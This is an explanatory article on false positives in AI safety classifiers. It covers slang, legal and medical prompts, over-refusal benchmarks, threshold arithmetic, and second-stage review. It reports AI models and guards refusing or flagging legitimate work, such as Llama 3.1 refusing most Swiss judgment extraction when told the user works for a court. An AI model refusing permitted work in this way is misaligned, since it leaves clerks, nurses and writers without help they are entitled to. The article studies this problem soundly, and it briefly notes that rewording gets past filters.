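Guards that cover many languages can also do badly in one of them. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16 to 17 percent of Polish prompts, according to human raters who applied each guard's own definition of harm.

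### Slang, fiction and professional language

A reclaimed slur is one that the people it was aimed at now use among themselves. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by members of the communities concerned. WildGuard, which was designed for requests to AI systems rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them. Across the systems, agreement with the community's labels was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

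Chance and Chang also added an exemption for reclaimed language to the written policy for another guard, ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the exemption made the guard more lenient without making it better at telling the two apart, although the larger drop for reclaimed uses may reflect a slight improvement.

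Legal language can set off a filter because court documents describe crimes. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes harmless legal prompts based on the rules of the California Bar. Llama Guard 2 flagged an average of 90 percent of them, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 60 percent. Two other guards flagged none, but this is useful only if they also catch harmful legal requests.

Chat models can also refuse legitimate requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 19 percent of the paragraphs, and 69 percent when the request began by saying that the user worked for a national supreme court. Two of the other models refused less than 1 percent either way, so legal subject matter doesn't make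 refusals inevitable.

Even when a medical question is risky, a refusal alone may not be enough. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four guard models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. The guards prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and gave users little safe help. Every query calls for refusal, caution or redirection, so the results don't show how often the guards flag routine clinical questions.

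Verse and fiction are the styles builders are most likely to add to adversarial training, but published false positive rates for harmless requests in those styles are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from the restyled answers that Pinneri and Louizos tested and the harmless role-play requests that Sangfor's original filter blocked. A builder who trains on harmful verse or fiction will have to measure how often the classifier flags harmless requests in the same style.

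### What over-refusal tests measure

An over-refusal test measures how often a system refuses or flags harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of the word "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that the over-refusal rate uses only the safe prompts. OR-Bench, a successor to *XSTest*, has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, produced by automatic rewriting.

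XSTest and OR-Bench are good at exposing filters that rely on keywords. They are much less useful for finding filters that react to style, because XSTest consists mainly of short, plain questions and OR-Bench's prompts all come from one rewriting process. A test without poems, for example, would not reveal that a filter flags every poem.

XSTest is also small, with 250 safe prompts. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flagged 12 of them, or 4.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 8 percent. Some XSTest labels are debatable, and *GLiGuard* attributes a notable portion of its apparent false positives to them.

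Scores on these tests also don't measure the false positive rate in real use. On XSTest and OR-Bench, most versions of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 14 to 15 percent of harmless requests, and the best flagged 6 percent. The versions flagged 3.7 to 5.1 percent of ordinary harmless text traffic. Tests on easy texts can understate the rate. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the larger Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.06 percent of requests from collections of math problems, programming tasks and general questions, about a thousandth of its rate on the California Bar prompts. The gap between ordinary and difficult prompts is sometimes small. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 1.4 percent of ordinary instructions and 2.2 percent of a sample from OR-Bench.

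### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The table compares two thresholds and shows the effect of adding a second classifier to the stricter one.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
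| Catches 90%, flags 0.5% of harmless requests | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Catches 95%, flags 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The same, with a second classifier checking every flag | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second catches 50 more harmful requests but flags 4,995 more harmless ones, or about 100 false alarms for each extra catch. The overall false positive rate of 1 percent does not show this ratio.

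The overall false alarm rate also doesn't show which writers are flagged most often. Suppose the builder measured the 0.5 percent rate on plain prose, but 2 percent of harmless requests are in marked styles and the filter flags a tenth of those. These 19,980 requests produce 1,998 false alarms, while the other 979,020 produce 4,895. The overall rate rises only to 0.69 percent, but requests in a marked style are flagged 20 times as often as the rest. If each request has an independent chance of being flagged, someone who sends 20 requests a day in a marked style will be blocked at least once on 88 percent of days, compared with about 10 percent for someone who writes plain prose.

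A builder should report the false positive rate for each style and dialect, along with the share of harmful requests caught in the same style. This takes more data than most tests have. A tester needs about 600 harmless texts in a style, with no false positives, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate for that style is below 0.5 percent. The texts should include some on sensitive subjects, and people who normally write that way should supply or check them.

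If false-alarm rates differ between groups of writers, moving a shared threshold won't fix the disparity. *How AI Fails* (2025) makes this point about a toxicity classifier that scored one dialect higher than another for the same content, so it flagged one group more at any threshold. A separate, more lenient threshold for that dialect would even out the false alarms, but it would also leave its speakers less protected from abuse and give other people a reason to rewrite harmful requests in the dialect. It is better to add harmless examples to the training data in every style used for adversarial training, in the same proportion as the harmful ones, and then measure the rates again.

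### Choosing thresholds by severity

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what a miss would cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the filter should flag anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being harmful. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the threshold drops to about 0.01 percent. Missing weapons content is much worse than missing an insult, so a single threshold for every kind of harm will be too strict for insults or too lenient for weapons.

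The p in this formula is the probability in real traffic, which a classifier's score usually isn't. About 35 percent of HaloGuard 1.0's examples are harmful. Suppose a classifier trained on such a mixture gives a request a score of 0.5, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. To convert the score, multiply its odds by the odds of harm in real traffic and divide by those in training:

1 × (0.001/0.999) / (0.35/0.65) = 0.0019

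The probability of harm is then about 0.2 percent, while a score of 0.99 corresponds to about 16 percent. The conversion assumes that harmful and harmless requests otherwise resemble the training examples, so the operator should check it against a labeled sample of traffic.

HaloGuard 1.0 sorts its policies into four tiers of risk. Chemical and biological weapons are in the critical tier, with zero tolerance and few harmless exceptions. Hate speech and support for people at risk of self-harm are in a tier expected to produce many false positives. The tiers mainly shape the training data. The guard's final verdict is only safe or unsafe, but it also reports a category and its confidence, which an operator can use to set a different threshold for each kind of harm.

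### Sending uncertain cases to a second classifier

The operator can send flagged requests to a larger model instead of refusing them outright. Running that model on every request would cost too much. In the last row of the table, this second classifier receives 10,940 requests, about 1 percent of the traffic. It confirms 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the harmless ones. Together, the two classifiers catch as many harmful requests as the more lenient single filter, with a fifth of the false alarms.

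That result depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. If both tend to flag harmless verse, the second might uphold half of the 1,998 false alarms in marked styles, and those writers would gain much less than everyone else. The builder should measure the second classifier on harmless texts that the first one flagged, separately for each style. It helps if the second classifier comes from a different model family and its training data includes harmless examples in the same styles.

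When the second classifier is also unsure, the operator can ask the user to clarify, give a more general answer or send the case to a person. HaloGuard 1.0's developers suggest automatically blocking a clear request for help with a cyberattack, but sending a doubtful request for professional advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

### Who should bear the errors

The argument for a strict threshold is strongest when a single miss could kill many people, but the rarer harmful requests are, the more false alarms there are for each one caught. If one request in a million is harmful, moving from the looser threshold in the table to the stricter one adds about 100,000 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught, compared with 100 in the earlier calculation. Preventing help with a weapon capable of mass casualties could still justify that, since no number of wrongly blocked chemistry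 students is comparable to mass deaths. The strict threshold also needs to cover only a few narrow subjects, so most people would never encounter it. Anthropic's latest filter against such weapons flags about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

People who are refused can object that the calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Refusing a joke does almost no harm, but other refusals may leave a court clerk without a translation or a nurse without an answer about an overdose. The harm also falls on the same people repeatedly. Kucherenko and colleagues point out that confidentiality rules push legal staff towards small models that run on their own machines, so a lawyer whose model refuses may not be free to try a better one elsewhere.

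A strict threshold also deters innocent users more than determined ones. Somebody determined to get harmful instructions will reword a blocked request and try again, while an innocent user may give up or not know which words caused the trouble. If rewording usually succeeds, the stricter threshold stops few determined users but still blocks innocent ones. It is therefore justified only if adaptive tests show that it still catches more harmful requests after they have been reworded. For most everyday harms, where a single answer does limited damage, the operator would usually do better to keep the threshold moderate and spend money on a second classifier.
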